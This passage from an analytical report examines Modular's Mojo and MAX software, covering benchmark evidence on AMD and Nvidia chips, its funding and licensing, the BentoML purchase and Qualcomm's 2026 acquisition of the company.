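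With 256 atoms, Mojo took 25.3 seconds on the AMD chip and HIP took 0.18. On the Nvidia chip, Mojo was 2.5 times faster than CUDA in the same test. With 1,024 atoms, however, it took 147 seconds and CUDA took 2.7. The team could not explain either result and suspected that it had hit "a corner case in the language". One possible cause, which the study did not test, is that the compiler did not use the single instruction that some chips have for atomic addition, and instead produced a loop that keeps retrying the addition.

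Godoy and colleagues also averaged each workload's ratios into a portability score. Hartree-Fock scored 0.92, which they call misleading because Mojo's lead on one chip offsets its failure on the other. A harmonic mean, which gives more weight to slow results, is more informative, and for 256 atoms it is 0.014.

These failures matter more to scientists than to MAX's customers, because most inference kernels depend much less on atomic operations. None of the study's four workloads uses tensor cores, so the study didn't test the kernels that matter most for inference.

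### Later outside measurements

No outside team appears to have repeated the Oak Ridge tests with a newer version of Mojo. The ratios apply to the June 2025 compiler, and Modular may have closed some of the gaps since then.

*Mojo: A Promising Tool for Scalable Financial AI Efficiency* (June 2026) tested the beta of Mojo 1.0, but only on the CPU of an Apple laptop. A dot product took 3.7 milliseconds in Mojo and 2.8 in NumPy, which calls a library that Apple tuned by hand. Mojo did better on calculations for which no such library exists. It ran a moving average 177 times faster than plain Python, although plain Python is a weak baseline, as it was in Modular's Mandelbrot tests.

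In *HipKittens*, Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025) tested Modular's attention kernel, which matters for inference. They ran Modular's own benchmark on an MI355X on 6 November 2025 and found that the Mojo kernel reached 50% of the speed of the best available kernels. Two months earlier, Modular had advertised "peak performance" on that chip. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival framework, and some of them work for AMD, but they give the exact command they ran so that others can check the result.

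Hu and colleagues blame the result on bank conflicts. A GPU's fast shared memory consists of separate banks, and threads must queue if they need different data from the same bank at once. Programmers avoid this by rearranging the data. On Nvidia's chips one arrangement works for every size of matrix instruction, but on AMD's the right arrangement varies by instruction. AMD had not documented the details, so the researchers wrote a program to work them out.

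Their work also shows that AMD chips can run faster than they do with HIP, the Oak Ridge team's baseline. One of their attention kernels ran at 855 trillion operations a second when AMD's HIP compiler assigned the registers, and at 1,024 trillion when they assigned them themselves.

### Results from Modular and its partners

Nearly all the other published figures come from Modular, whose staff measured every result in the table. In June 2025, Modular (2025) compared MAX with existing open-source servers on AMD's GPUs, using Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Mistral and other language models. Modular's page on the partnership with AMD identifies the baseline as vLLM 0.9.1. In *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell*, Taha, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a single kernel on Nvidia's B200. Modular's *Day Zero Launch* (2026) covers Google's Gemma 4 on the same chip.

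| Date | Chip | Task | Baseline | Modular's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AMD MI300 and MI325 | Serving, mostly prefill | vLLM 0.9.1 | Up to 53% more throughput |
| June 2025 | AMD MI300 and MI325 | Serving, mostly decode | vLLM 0.9.1 | Up to 32% more throughput |
| June 2025 | AMD MI325 | Serving ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations | vLLM on Nvidia's H200 | Equal or higher throughput |
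| September 2025 | Nvidia B200 | Multiplying 4,096 by 4,096 matrices | cuBLAS | 100.6% of its speed |
| September 2025 | AMD MI355X | Multiplying 8,192 by 8,192 matrices | hipBLASLt | 103% of its speed |
| September 2025 | AMD MI355X | Serving, several workloads | AMD's own version of vLLM | Up to 2.2 times the throughput |
| April 2026 | Nvidia B200 | Serving Gemma 4 | vLLM 0.18.2, pre-release | 15% more throughput |

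The kernel results are the easiest to believe. On the MI355X, Modular's matrix multiplication ran at 1,611 trillion operations a second. Hu and colleagues' own kernel reached 1,610 trillion on the same chip and matrix size, which makes Modular's figure plausible. But both rows describe one favourable size. On the B200, Taha and colleagues report that the same kernel reached about 90% of cuBLAS's speed on 8,192 by 8,192 matrices before further tuning. After they tuned it for the shapes in Gemma 3, it matched the best alternative or beat it by up to 6%.

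TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out only AMD GPUs, gave Modular its access to the MI355X and offers MAX to its customers. In a case study, AMD credits the combination with up to twice the throughput and savings of about 40–60% compared with Nvidia's B200. In a disclaimer at the end, AMD attributes these figures to TensorWave, Modular or both, and says it has not verified them. Modular advertises savings of 70% on its page about the partnership.

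In the September 2025 announcement, Modular also reported 2.5 times the throughput on the B200 for a text-to-speech model from Inworld, a customer, but did not name the baseline.

### What kernel studies and serving benchmarks can show

A kernel study such as Oak Ridge's compares two programs that do the same calculation on the same chip. Any difference in performance must come from the compiler or how the programmers wrote the code, and researchers can often find the cause with a profiler. The result is little help in predicting what a customer would gain, because a language model uses many kernels and a server also has to schedule requests and manage the KV cache.

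A serving benchmark measures the tokens per second that customers pay for, but not which parts of the system account for an advantage. On the MI355X, Modular's matrix multiplication was 3% faster than AMD's library, while MAX as a whole was up to 2.2 times faster than AMD's version of vLLM. Most of that lead must have come from other kernels, scheduling or weaknesses in the baseline. Sharpe and colleagues also credit the whole system rather than the kernels alone.

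The two kinds of test can therefore seem to contradict each other even when both are right. If attention takes a fifth of a server's running time, doubling the speed of the attention kernel saves only a tenth of the total. So MAX could have beaten vLLM even with an attention kernel that ran at half the speed of the fastest one.

Comparisons with vLLM also go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that vLLM's throughput for one large model on the MI355X rose 7.7-fold in 25 days. Part of the gain came from fixing a single check in the code. With the model spread over eight GPUs, each GPU had fewer attention heads than AMD's fast kernel accepted, so vLLM had been falling back on a slower one. The 7.7-fold gain is more than three times as large as MAX's best lead over AMD's version of vLLM, so a benchmark against a version with such a fault can mislead badly.

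Results also depend on the workload. In SemiAnalysis's serving benchmark, InferenceMAX (unrelated to Modular's MAX), AMD's chips beat Nvidia's of the same generation for some models and speeds per user and lost for others. Modular's "up to" figures give the best case from such a range.

Modular's comparison across chipmakers was also weak because it changed both the software and the hardware, setting MAX on an AMD chip against vLLM on an Nvidia chip. Running MAX on both would have tested portability better. The MI355X and the B200 suit such a test well because both have a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second and their peak 16-bit speeds are within about 15% of each other.

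The Gemma 4 launch came close to such a test, but Modular published a speed only for the B200. On a set of hard general questions, the model running on MAX scored 84.72% on the B200 and 84.94% on the MI355X. On two other tests, the two chips' scores differed by at most about 1.6 points. This is good evidence that the model works correctly on both chips.

### The cost of adding a chip

Sharpe and colleagues give the most detailed account of the effort involved. Two engineers prepared MAX for the MI355X in two weeks, making 20 small changes to the code. One of them took a holiday during that time. Before they had access to the chip, they checked the instructions that Mojo's compiler would produce for it.

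Most of the changes were the kind that Mojo's compile-time parameters are meant to make easy. For example, AMD had enlarged the shared memory from 64 to 160 kilobytes, so the engineers chose larger tiles. The same matrix multiplication code still worked on the MI300 and MI325.

However, those two chips are close relatives of the MI355X, and Modular already supported them. The two weeks are therefore the time it took to add a new generation from a familiar maker. Modular needed about six months to get from its first Nvidia preview to official AMD support, though its engineers did much else in that time. The quick start also left work unfinished, because the team reached the attention kernel only in the second week, and Hu and colleagues later measured that kernel at half speed.

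Modular explains the short schedule by saying that 99.9% of its software does not depend on the chip. That figure is approximate at best, because 0.1% of the code Modular had published by May 2025 is about 450 lines, and the AMD matrix multiplication kernel alone has about 500. Even if the share is roughly right, the chip-specific code largely determines how fast the rest runs.

### Does top speed still require chip-specific code?

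This is the most serious objection to Modular's claim, and the company's own kernels are evidence for it. Taha and colleagues built a matrix multiplication kernel for the B200 in stages. A simple version without tensor cores reached 0.3% of cuBLAS's speed, and basic use of the tensor cores raised this to 8.8%. Better memory layouts, Nvidia's data-copying engine and an instruction that lets two processors work together raised it to 20.4%.

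Pipelining, in which the chip loads the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones, brought the largest gain and raised the speed to 81.1% of cuBLAS's. Engineers pipeline kernels on every GPU, but the code for it relies on Nvidia's own mechanisms for coordinating threads. The last step, from 84.7% to 100.6%, used Blackwell's built-in scheduler, which gives new tiles to idle processors and has no equivalent in AMD's chips.

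FlashAttention-3's division of threads into loading and calculating groups is common in fast Nvidia kernels but works less well on AMD's chips. The loading groups need few registers, and on Nvidia's chips they can give the rest to the calculating groups. AMD's hardware divides the registers equally, so the loading groups hold registers they don't need. Hu and colleagues measured their matrix multiplication on AMD's MI355X at 1,278 trillion operations a second with dedicated loading groups and 1,610 trillion without them.

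Modular isolates such differences within one codebase. In *Structured Mojo Kernels Part 4*, Riccardi (2026) divides a kernel into three replaceable components: one moves data, one coordinates the threads and one does the arithmetic. On AMD's chips, for example, the coordinating component can make two groups of threads take turns loading and calculating, which Hu and colleagues had also found to work well. The division into tiles, the description of memory layouts and the compile-time settings stay the same on both makers' chips.

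Riccardi supports this with two examples. Adding convolution, an operation common in image models, took about 130 lines of specific code, compared with 870 in Nvidia's CUTLASS library. Adding a compact number format took 200 lines instead of 1,500. He reports no loss of speed in either case. Both examples are Blackwell kernels, so they show that engineers can reuse components for a new operation but don't show that a kernel can move to another maker's chip.

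In April 2026, Modular still had separate implementations of matrix multiplication for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's chips. Riccardi points readers to a separate directory for each, and Modular's *sm100* reference page describes a package that serves only Blackwell. He lists a single kernel for both makers as future work and expects it to be slow until engineers specialise its parts. He defines portability as "progressive specialization, not source compatibility", a more modest promise than "Write once, run anywhere".

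The objection is therefore correct about the fastest kernels, but Modular's approach still has advantages. Developers can write a model once, and simpler kernels such as the triad need no special versions. The specialised code is in the same language and repository as the other code, so engineers can share tools and test changes together. A company that uses CUDA on one chip and HIP on another has to maintain two sets of kernels itself.

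Other portable systems have run into the same limit. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that when Meta's engineers moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA, the company's own accelerator, 11 worked well enough without a redesign and 5 needed rewriting. Some kernels also relied on unused entries being zero, which is true on certain GPUs but which Triton does not guarantee. The engineers accepted a small loss of peak speed in exchange for faster development, and concluded that complex kernels may be worth writing separately for each chip.

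MAX customers depended on Modular's engineers to decide which chips received specialised kernels. A chip without these kernels might run the same programs at a fraction of its possible speed.

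## Investors, valuations and the search for revenue, 2022 to spring 2026

Modular relied on investors to pay its compiler and kernel engineers. It raised $380 million in three rounds while giving away most of its software, and it changed its plan for making money several times.

### Three rounds of funding

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $30 million | GV | None reported | Build a common software layer for many kinds of chip |
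| August 2023 | $100 million | General Catalyst | About $600 million | Improve Mojo and the inference engine |
| September 2025 | $250 million | US Innovative Technology fund | $1.6 billion | Expand in the cloud, support more chips and enter AI training |

A private company's valuation is the price investors pay for one share in a funding round, multiplied by the total number of shares. The research firm Sacra describes the $1.6 billion as a post-money valuation, which includes the new cash. On that basis, the investors who put in $250 million received just under 16% of the company.

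All three funding amounts and the $1.6 billion valuation come from Modular. GV announced the first round without giving a figure, and Modular supplied it a year later in *We've raised $100M to fix AI infrastructure for the world's developers* (2023). The $600 million valuation comes from Sacra. It is consistent with Modular's statement (2025) that the third round almost tripled the valuation, since $1.6 billion is about 2.7 times $600 million.

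GV's co-investors in the first round included Greylock, Factory and SV Angel. In GV's *Modular and Qualcomm*, the investor who led the deal recalls sending Lattner a cold email in 2018 and then discussing the future of computing with him on hikes. GV had already backed the AI chip company SambaNova and several AI software start-ups. It concluded from those investments that hardware makes breakthroughs possible but that software "holds the enduring, defensible value". GV published this account after Modular agreed to sell itself, so hindsight may have made the reasoning seem clearer than it was at the time.

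Modular raised its second round during a shortage of GPUs. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Modular* (2023) argues that the chips companies already had were running far below their potential, largely because of incompatible software. Better software would therefore have partly made up for the shortage. Modular planned to spend the money on Mojo and the inference engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Modular nabs $100M for its AI programming language and inference engine* (2023).

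Investor Thomas Tull's US Innovative Technology fund led the third round. DFJ Growth joined the round, as did all the existing investors. Modular had about 130 employees at the time. Krystal Hu of Reuters reported that the company would hire more engineers and salespeople and expand from inference into training.

### Free software, with conditions

Modular had open-sourced much of its code by then, but companies that installed MAX and Mojo also had to accept its community licence for the closed compilers. Lattner told DFJ Growth that the company kept control of the core compiler "for both technical and business reasons". Modular could decide who had to pay as long as customers needed that compiler.

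At first, Modular's conditions for free use depended on what the customer sold. Under the *MAX & Mojo Community License* (2024), a company could use the software on any number of chips for free, but it needed permission to sell AI training, inference or hosting to others. Without this restriction, a large cloud provider could have taken the free software and sold the service itself.

In April 2025 Modular introduced license conditions based on the type of chip (*A New, Simpler License for MAX and Mojo*, 2025).

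| Use | Intel, AMD and Arm CPUs, and Nvidia GPUs | All other accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Research, hobbies and learning | Free, no limit | Free, no limit |
| Commercial production | Free, no limit | Free for up to eight devices, then by agreement with Modular |

A company could run MAX on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs without paying, but it needed a contract to use more than eight accelerators from other makers. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so a second AMD server would exceed the limit. The limit applied to the total across all locations and all makers other than Nvidia, so four AMD GPUs in one data centre and four other non-Nvidia accelerators elsewhere used up the allowance.

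The ban on selling AI services remained for a time. *How much does it cost to use Modlar products?*, a discussion on Modular's forum, lists it alongside the eight-device limit. By March 2026 the licence no longer included the ban, but the conditions on publicity had become stricter. In 2025 Modular had asked commercial users for a logo and a short account of their project. The terms in Modular (2026) required them to report their use within 30 days, allow the company to use their name in its marketing, and display "Powered by Modular" on their products. The terms also allowed Modular to collect data on how they used the software.

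Anyone who wanted to run an application on custom hardware they had designed also needed Modular's written approval, which it could refuse. This gave Modular a way to charge chipmakers for supporting their products.

### Why Nvidia users paid nothing

Lattner told Latent Space that pricing differed between chips because Nvidia already dominated the market and "CUDA is already free", so charging Nvidia users would only have slowed the spread of MAX and Mojo. He also hoped that PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang would build on MAX, which would have been harder to arrange if most of their users had to pay for it.

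This explains why Modular gave its software away on Nvidia's chips but not why it charged for it on AMD's, since AMD's own software is also free. The more likely reason is that customers had more to gain from using Modular's software on AMD's chips. A company that switched to AMD's cheaper chips could pay Modular out of what it saved on hardware, while one that stayed with Nvidia could already use mature free software.

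The policy still conflicted with Modular's purpose because it added a cost to leaving Nvidia. In spring 2026 a developer, qdaicho, asked in *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification* whether there was a technical reason for the limit, and argued that a new language was worth learning only if its owner could not later restrict where people used it. Modular replied that it was "actively working through" the feedback. It removed the device limits in August 2026, after the sale to Qualcomm.

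### From contracts to a hosted service

Modular's first paid offer was an enterprise contract. In June 2025 Lattner said that customers who wanted cluster management and support would pay a fee for each GPU. According to Modular, the contract included guaranteed response times, an account manager, access to its engineers and priority for feature requests.

Lattner thought companies would pay because GPUs are harder to manage than ordinary cloud servers. A customer may have to commit to a GPU for three years, but few companies know their needs that far ahead, and Nvidia releases a better GPU within about a year. He claimed that routing requests intelligently could improve costs about fivefold, but Modular reported only that its own router more than doubled throughput.

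By September 2025, Hu reported, Modular had broadened its plans to include charging enterprises by consumption and sharing revenue with cloud providers. Sacra describes the revenue share as a percentage of what customers spend on cloud platforms that include Modular's software. This would have let Modular reach the cloud providers' customers without a large sales force. Neither source gives the percentage or names a provider that had agreed to share revenue.

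The third approach was to run models for customers. Companies that did this sold access to a model through an "endpoint", an address to which an application sends its requests. Lattner had said that these companies took control of AI away from their customers, and that Modular wanted to give it to them. But he admitted that the companies' revenue had grown much faster than Modular's, because they had not had to build a replacement for CUDA first. By April 2026 Modular was advertising its own managed endpoints, and it presented the choice of GPU maker as its advantage over rivals.

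Modular charges by the token for models on shared GPUs and by time for GPUs reserved for one customer. It also installs and manages its software in customers' own cloud accounts and charges by the minute for this service.

A hosted service lets Modular profit directly from faster software. Suppose it rents an H100 for $3 an hour to serve Llama 3.1 8B to 128 users and gets 4,400 tokens a second from it, about half the theoretical limit. That makes 15.8 million tokens an hour, which cost 19 cents per million. If Modular sells them for 25 cents per million, it earns 6 cents. Software that is 20% faster cuts the cost to 16 cents and raises the profit by about half, to 9 cents. Under the community licence, a customer with Nvidia GPUs would have kept all of that gain.

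The rent and price in this example are illustrative. If customers use the GPU only half the time, the cost rises to 38 cents per million tokens and Modular loses money on every sale. A company that only licenses software does not take this risk. Hosting also put Modular in competition with some of the cloud providers it hoped to share revenue with.

### The purchase of BentoML

Modular bought much of the cloud technology it needed. On 10 February 2026 it announced the purchase of BentoML, whose open-source software packages AI models with the code they depend on and runs them as online services. BentoML also sold a managed version, BentoCloud, which could work across several cloud providers or inside a customer's own cloud account. Neither company published the price.

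Modular and BentoML had worked together on customers' systems for several months before the acquisition, according to *BentoML Joins Modular* (Lattner, Yang and Davis, 2026). Chaoyu Yang, the second author, founded BentoML. Modular's MAX could make a model run fast on a given chip, while BentoML could obtain the servers, deploy the model, monitor it and add or remove copies. BentoML called the deal a "strategic product acquisition" and promised to keep serving its existing customers.

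In a question-and-answer session on Modular's forum, BentoML's team said that BentoCloud would become the basis for Modular Cloud. Lattner said Mammoth, Modular's own cluster software, already worked well within BentoML and would remain part of the product. Modular also repeated its plan to make all of Mojo open source by the end of 2026. It would then be unable to charge for access to the Mojo compiler, which gave it another reason to sell a service.

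Lattner and colleagues write that more than 10,000 organisations used BentoML, including over 50 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. But BentoML's main product was free, so most of these organisations may never have paid. Buying BentoML gave Modular many potential customers and a working cloud service, but it is unclear how much revenue came with them.

### Customers without a revenue figure

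In its September 2025 announcement, Modular named Inworld, which makes AI voices, and SF Compute, which sells time on GPUs, as enterprises it worked with. It also listed the trading firm Jane Street, the cloud providers Oracle, AWS, Lambda Labs and TensorWave, and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. It described them all as members of an "emerging alliance", without saying which were paying customers and which were partners. Hu wrote that Modular "serves" Oracle, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, which also leaves unclear whether they were paying customers. GV later mentioned hedge funds, large cloud companies and chipmakers that used Modular's software to develop their own chips, but did not name them.

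Modular did not publish a revenue figure before the sale, and neither Hu's report nor Sacra's profile contains one. The company did report that hundreds of thousands of developers used its software and that it helped produce trillions of tokens a day. Those numbers suggest real use, but a company could produce many of those tokens by running MAX on thousands of Nvidia GPUs without paying Modular.

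Modular also said that it had tens of thousands of downloads a month and that the number was growing by 75% each month. At that rate, downloads would have multiplied more than 800-fold in a year, so such growth can only have lasted a short time. The $1.6 billion valuation therefore reflected what investors expected Modular to earn, and outsiders could not compare it with what the company was earning.

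### Independence or a larger owner

Modular's investors thought that a neutral software company could become large on its own. Sam Fort of DFJ Growth called Modular "VMware for the AI era". VMware's hypervisors let one physical computer run several operating systems at once, and it became a very large business by selling them to companies with servers from many makers. DFJ Growth expected companies to need a similar freedom to choose among makers of AI chips, because those companies were investing huge sums without knowing which suppliers would win.

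Modular called its neutrality among chipmakers a "Switzerland" strategy. Lattner told Hu that he wanted "a level playing field" and did not want to crush Nvidia. A neutral company could also spread its engineering costs over many chips and sell to chipmakers that did not want to build all their own software. Lattner (2025) noted in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* that chipmakers had spent billions on AI accelerators for more than a decade and that Nvidia still dominated. If they lacked the software to compete, they had good reason to pay Modular for it.

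The comparison with VMware is less encouraging than it first appears. VMware's software ran mostly on processors that shared one instruction set, whereas Modular had to write specialised kernels for each family of accelerators. Hardware companies also controlled VMware for most of its history. The storage maker EMC bought it in 2004 and later became part of Dell, and the chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware in 2023.

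Sacra gave several reasons why Modular might struggle as an independent company. Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for AI accelerators and could bundle software with its chips. It had also bought two independent makers of AI software, OctoAI and Run:ai. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could combine their own compilers and chips with cloud services that companies already used. Sacra also doubted that customers disliked being tied to Nvidia enough to change their software.

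Competing with free software was probably Modular's most serious problem. Nvidia can pay its software engineers from the profit on its chips, while Modular had to find something else to sell. Its licence reflected this weakness, because Modular charged nothing for self-hosted software on the chips that most customers used. Modular also relied on chipmakers or their partners for early access to new hardware, such as AMD's MI355X, which TensorWave provided.

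Modular would not necessarily have failed as an independent company. It had raised $250 million nine months before it agreed to the sale, and its hosted service was too new to judge. But a chipmaker, unlike ordinary investors, could profit from owning Modular even if MAX and Mojo earned little themselves, provided that better software helped it sell more accelerators. Qualcomm offered stock worth more than $3.9 billion, according to Law360's *Qualcomm To Acquire AI Software Startup Modular For $3.9B*. That was well over twice Modular's valuation the previous September, and the prospect of extra accelerator sales may help explain the higher price.

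By selling to a chipmaker, Modular gave up the neutrality that had attracted its investors and partners. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* called it "key" that Modular's software keep working across platforms, even though its new owner had begun selling its own inference chips.

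## Qualcomm's agreement to buy Modular, June and July 2026

Bloomberg reported on 22 June 2026 that Qualcomm was in advanced talks to buy Modular for about $4 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026), people familiar with the talks thought an announcement might come within weeks, but warned that details could still change.

Qualcomm announced the agreement two days later, on the morning of its Investor Day, a meeting in New York where its executives presented their strategy to shareholders. Qualcomm (2026) said it expected to complete the purchase in the second half of the year, subject to regulators' approval.

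The deal closed within five weeks. Qualcomm's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives 28 July as the completion date. Qualcomm's press release is dated 29 July, the day the company published its quarterly results.

WIRED's article *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* reported that both founders and about 150 employees would join Qualcomm, and that Modular would remain a standalone entity in Los Altos, California, "for the foreseeable future". In the completion notice, Qualcomm (2026) said that Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud would continue as products and brands. It also named Lattner its executive vice president of advanced AI software and platforms.

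### What the shares were worth

Qualcomm offered Modular's owners up to 19.2 million shares instead of a fixed sum of money, according to *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push* (Rooprai, 2026). The article cites a Reuters calculation that the shares were worth $3.92 billion. That is about $204 a share, based on Qualcomm's last closing price before the announcement.

Qualcomm's share price had fallen by 28 July. Using that day's closing price, Qualcomm valued the deal at about $3.1 billion. It paid mainly with 18 million shares, which implies about $172 a share. The table compares these totals with the $1.6 billion valuation from Modular's September 2025 funding round.

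| | Shares | Price per share | Total value | Relative to $1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 24 June | Up to 19.2 million | About $204 | $3.92 billion | 2.5 times |
| Completion, 28 July | About 18 million | About $172 | About $3.1 billion | 1.9 times |
| Completion, leaving out shares that executives must still earn | About 14 million | About $172 | About $2.4 billion | 1.5 times |

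About three-quarters of the $800 million drop came from the lower share price and the rest from the smaller number of shares. The quarterly report gives no reason for the smaller number, but 19.2 million shares was always an upper limit.

Modular's owners therefore carried the risk of changes in Qualcomm's share price between June and July. Deutscher (2026), in *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade*, reported that the price rose 14% on the day of the announcement. If that rise is measured from $204, the full 19.2 million shares were briefly worth almost $4.5 billion. By completion, the share price had fallen by about a quarter from its level after the rise.

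Qualcomm's improved financial forecasts probably contributed more to the jump than the acquisition did, although the headline attributes it to both. Quartz (2026) reported that the shares were up only about 1% before the market opened that Wednesday, when investors already knew about the acquisition. They had also had two days to react to Bloomberg's report that the purchase was likely.

The deal was still good for the investors who had put $250 million into Modular ten months earlier. If they kept their stake of just under 16% and received the same percentage of Qualcomm's total payment, they would have held about $480 million in Qualcomm shares at completion.

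Issuing 18 million shares increased Qualcomm's share count by about 1.7%. The company had bought back 42 million shares in the preceding nine months, so the new shares reversed less than half of that reduction. Paying in cash would have used more than two-thirds of the $4.5 billion in cash it held at the end of June, although it also had $3.8 billion in securities it could sell.

### Shares that the executives must still earn

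About 4 million of the 18 million shares went to certain Modular executives, whom Qualcomm's quarterly report does not name. These shares were worth about $700 million at completion and depend on four more years of service. Qualcomm will record some of their value as compensation and the rest as part of the purchase price.

The value of the shares is split because they pay for both the executives' existing stakes in Modular and their future work. When someone must keep working to keep shares, accounting rules require the company to treat part of the shares' value as compensation. Qualcomm records the purchase price on its balance sheet as the cost of an asset, and the compensation as an expense that reduces its reported profit over the four years.

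Qualcomm had used the same arrangement seven months earlier, when it bought Alphawave, a maker of high-speed connections for data centres. Alphawave's executives received shares worth $746 million. Qualcomm counted $453 million as purchase price and $293 million as pay for four years of service. If it divided the Modular executives' shares in the same proportion, about $425 million would be price and $275 million would be pay, or roughly $69 million a year. That is small for a company that spent $2.6 billion on research and development in a single quarter.

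On that assumption, the accounting price of Modular would be about $2.8 billion, while everything Qualcomm handed over would still be worth $3.1 billion. Qualcomm had not yet worked out the split in July because the deal had closed only a day before the company published its results.

In its accounts for the Alphawave purchase, Qualcomm recorded $2.2 billion of the $2.3 billion price as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify separately. It attributed most of that goodwill to Alphawave's workforce. Modular's staff were probably also a large part of what Qualcomm was paying for, since Modular gave away much of its software. It had about 150 employees, so the $3.1 billion price was about $21 million per employee.

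### Money for employees and the right to sell

WIRED also reported that the deal "includes" $300 million for Modular's employees, or about $2 million each on average, so this money should not be added to the $3.92 billion. It also can't refer to the executives' 4 million shares, which were worth about $800 million at the June price.

Employees may receive their portion later, as they complete further service, which would explain why fewer shares changed hands at completion. At $204 a share, $300 million is about 1.5 million shares, and Qualcomm later registered 1.4 million fewer shares for resale than the 19.2 million it had said it might issue. The similarity between the two numbers may be a coincidence.

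Qualcomm issued the shares directly to Modular's owners in a private placement, which is a sale without a public offering. US law restricts how soon recipients of such shares can sell them on the open market. After the deal closed, Qualcomm removed that obstacle by registering the shares for resale. Newsquawk's *Qualcomm (QCOM) selling stockholders may resell up to 17.8mln shares* describes this as routine after a purchase paid for in stock.

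The registration created no new shares and did not require anyone to sell. It covered nearly all of the 18 million shares, so it must have included most of those that the executives still had to earn. Registration did not remove the service condition on those shares. Later filings would show who had sold. Qualcomm had followed the same procedure in 2021 after buying Nuvia, a processor start-up, when its *Prospectus* (2021) allowed the sellers to offer up to 1,177,635 shares.

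### Qualcomm's reliance on phones

Qualcomm is best known for its smartphone chips. According to Reuters' *Qualcomm nearing deal for AI chip startup Modular, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), it had been trying to depend less on the volatile smartphone market by selling processors for data centres and cars.

| Chips for | Revenue, April to June 2025 | Revenue, April to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
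| Phones | $6.33 billion | $5.09 billion | −20% |
| Cars | $0.98 billion | $1.59 billion | +61% |
| Computers, headsets, industrial and network equipment | $1.68 billion | $1.83 billion | +9% |

Growth in the two smaller groups offset only about 60% of the revenue Qualcomm lost on phones. Phone chips still brought in half of its total revenue of $9.95 billion. Patent licensing brought in another $1.28 billion, mainly from royalties on phones, so almost two-thirds of the company's revenue depended on phones. Two customers accounted for 43% of total revenue.

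The day after the Modular deal closed, Qualcomm's management said that sales in mobile and consumer electronics were falling and that the chip business's profit margins were under short-term pressure, according to the company's *Q3FY26 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Qualcomm was raising prices to restore the margins. The decline accelerated in the following quarter, when revenue from phone chips fell 26%, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). For the full financial year, which ended in September, total revenue fell 3% to $43.1 billion.

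Qualcomm responded by setting a target of $40 billion in revenue from products other than phone chips. In the quarter before the Modular deal closed, its chips for cars and other devices were selling at about $13.7 billion a year, so it would have to roughly triple those sales. In November it forecast that non-phone revenue would grow 60% in the financial year to September 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*. EconoTimes reports that Qualcomm also kept a target of $5 billion in data-centre revenue for that year.

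The data-centre target was very ambitious. Qualcomm reports its data-centre business together with its government work and other small units. Their combined revenue was $165 million in the quarter to June 2026, or about $660 million a year at that rate, and their pre-tax loss was $214 million, up from $10 million a year earlier.

### Data-centre chips in search of software

Qualcomm had spent several years assembling the hardware. When it agreed to buy Alphawave, Qualcomm (2025) said its Oryon processors and Hexagon AI accelerators were well suited to data centres, where demand for inference was growing. Alphawave added technology for moving data quickly between chips. Qualcomm completed that purchase in December 2025 for $2.3 billion, mostly in stock.

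Qualcomm also bought Ventana Micro Systems, which designs server processors around RISC-V, the open instruction set that Lattner had worked with at SiFive. RISC-V gives Qualcomm an alternative to Arm's instruction set, which its Oryon cores use, so the purchase made it less dependent on its Arm licence. Arm sued in 2022, after Qualcomm bought Nuvia, and sought the destruction of technology that it says is part of the Oryon cores. A US court ruled for Qualcomm in September 2025, but Arm appealed.

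In June 2026 Qualcomm introduced Dragonfly, a brand for its data-centre processors and AI accelerators, with Meta as the first customer. It was also designing custom chips for data centres, and WIRED wrote that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was reportedly an early customer. Quartz reported that Qualcomm planned to ship dedicated AI processors for data centres by the end of the year. In September Qualcomm announced it would work with Amazon on several generations of data-centre products.

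Qualcomm's software for data centres was much weaker. A phone maker largely controls the software on its devices and has months to get it working well with a new chip. A data-centre customer already has models, usually written in PyTorch and served with software such as vLLM, and wants them to run well as soon as the servers arrive. At that point a new accelerator may still lack tuned kernels. A very large customer such as Meta can employ engineers to write them, but most smaller customers cannot, so without better software Qualcomm would have been limited to a few big buyers.

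Qualcomm said in its announcement that Modular would help it achieve "optimal day-zero performance on new Qualcomm Technologies AI hardware", meaning that models would run at full speed from the day a chip came out. Two Modular engineers had prepared MAX for AMD's MI355X in two weeks, which was the best evidence that the company could do something similar for Qualcomm.

But Modular's platform still needed work to support Qualcomm's own accelerators. The announcement credited the platform with "industry-leading performance" on CPUs, GPUs, NPUs and custom chips. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is an accelerator built only for AI, such as Qualcomm's Hexagon. A month earlier, Dakkak's list of the chips that MAX ran on had included no NPUs. The MI355X was a GPU similar to chips that Modular already supported, but an NPU can differ from a GPU in how it divides work and stores data, so Qualcomm's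 accelerators were likely to need many new kernels.

Qualcomm's chip business made a pre-tax profit of about 26 cents per dollar of revenue in the quarter to June. At that margin, Qualcomm would need about $12 billion in extra chip sales to earn back the $3.1 billion purchase price. That is more than two years of data-centre revenue at the $5 billion target, even if Modular's software were the reason for every sale. This rough estimate leaves out Modular's own revenue and running costs, and margins on data-centre chips may differ. Still, the price makes sense mainly if Qualcomm expects its data-centre business to become much larger than $5 billion a year, or expects Modular's software to help it sell chips for phones, cars and computers too.

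### The Tenstorrent talks

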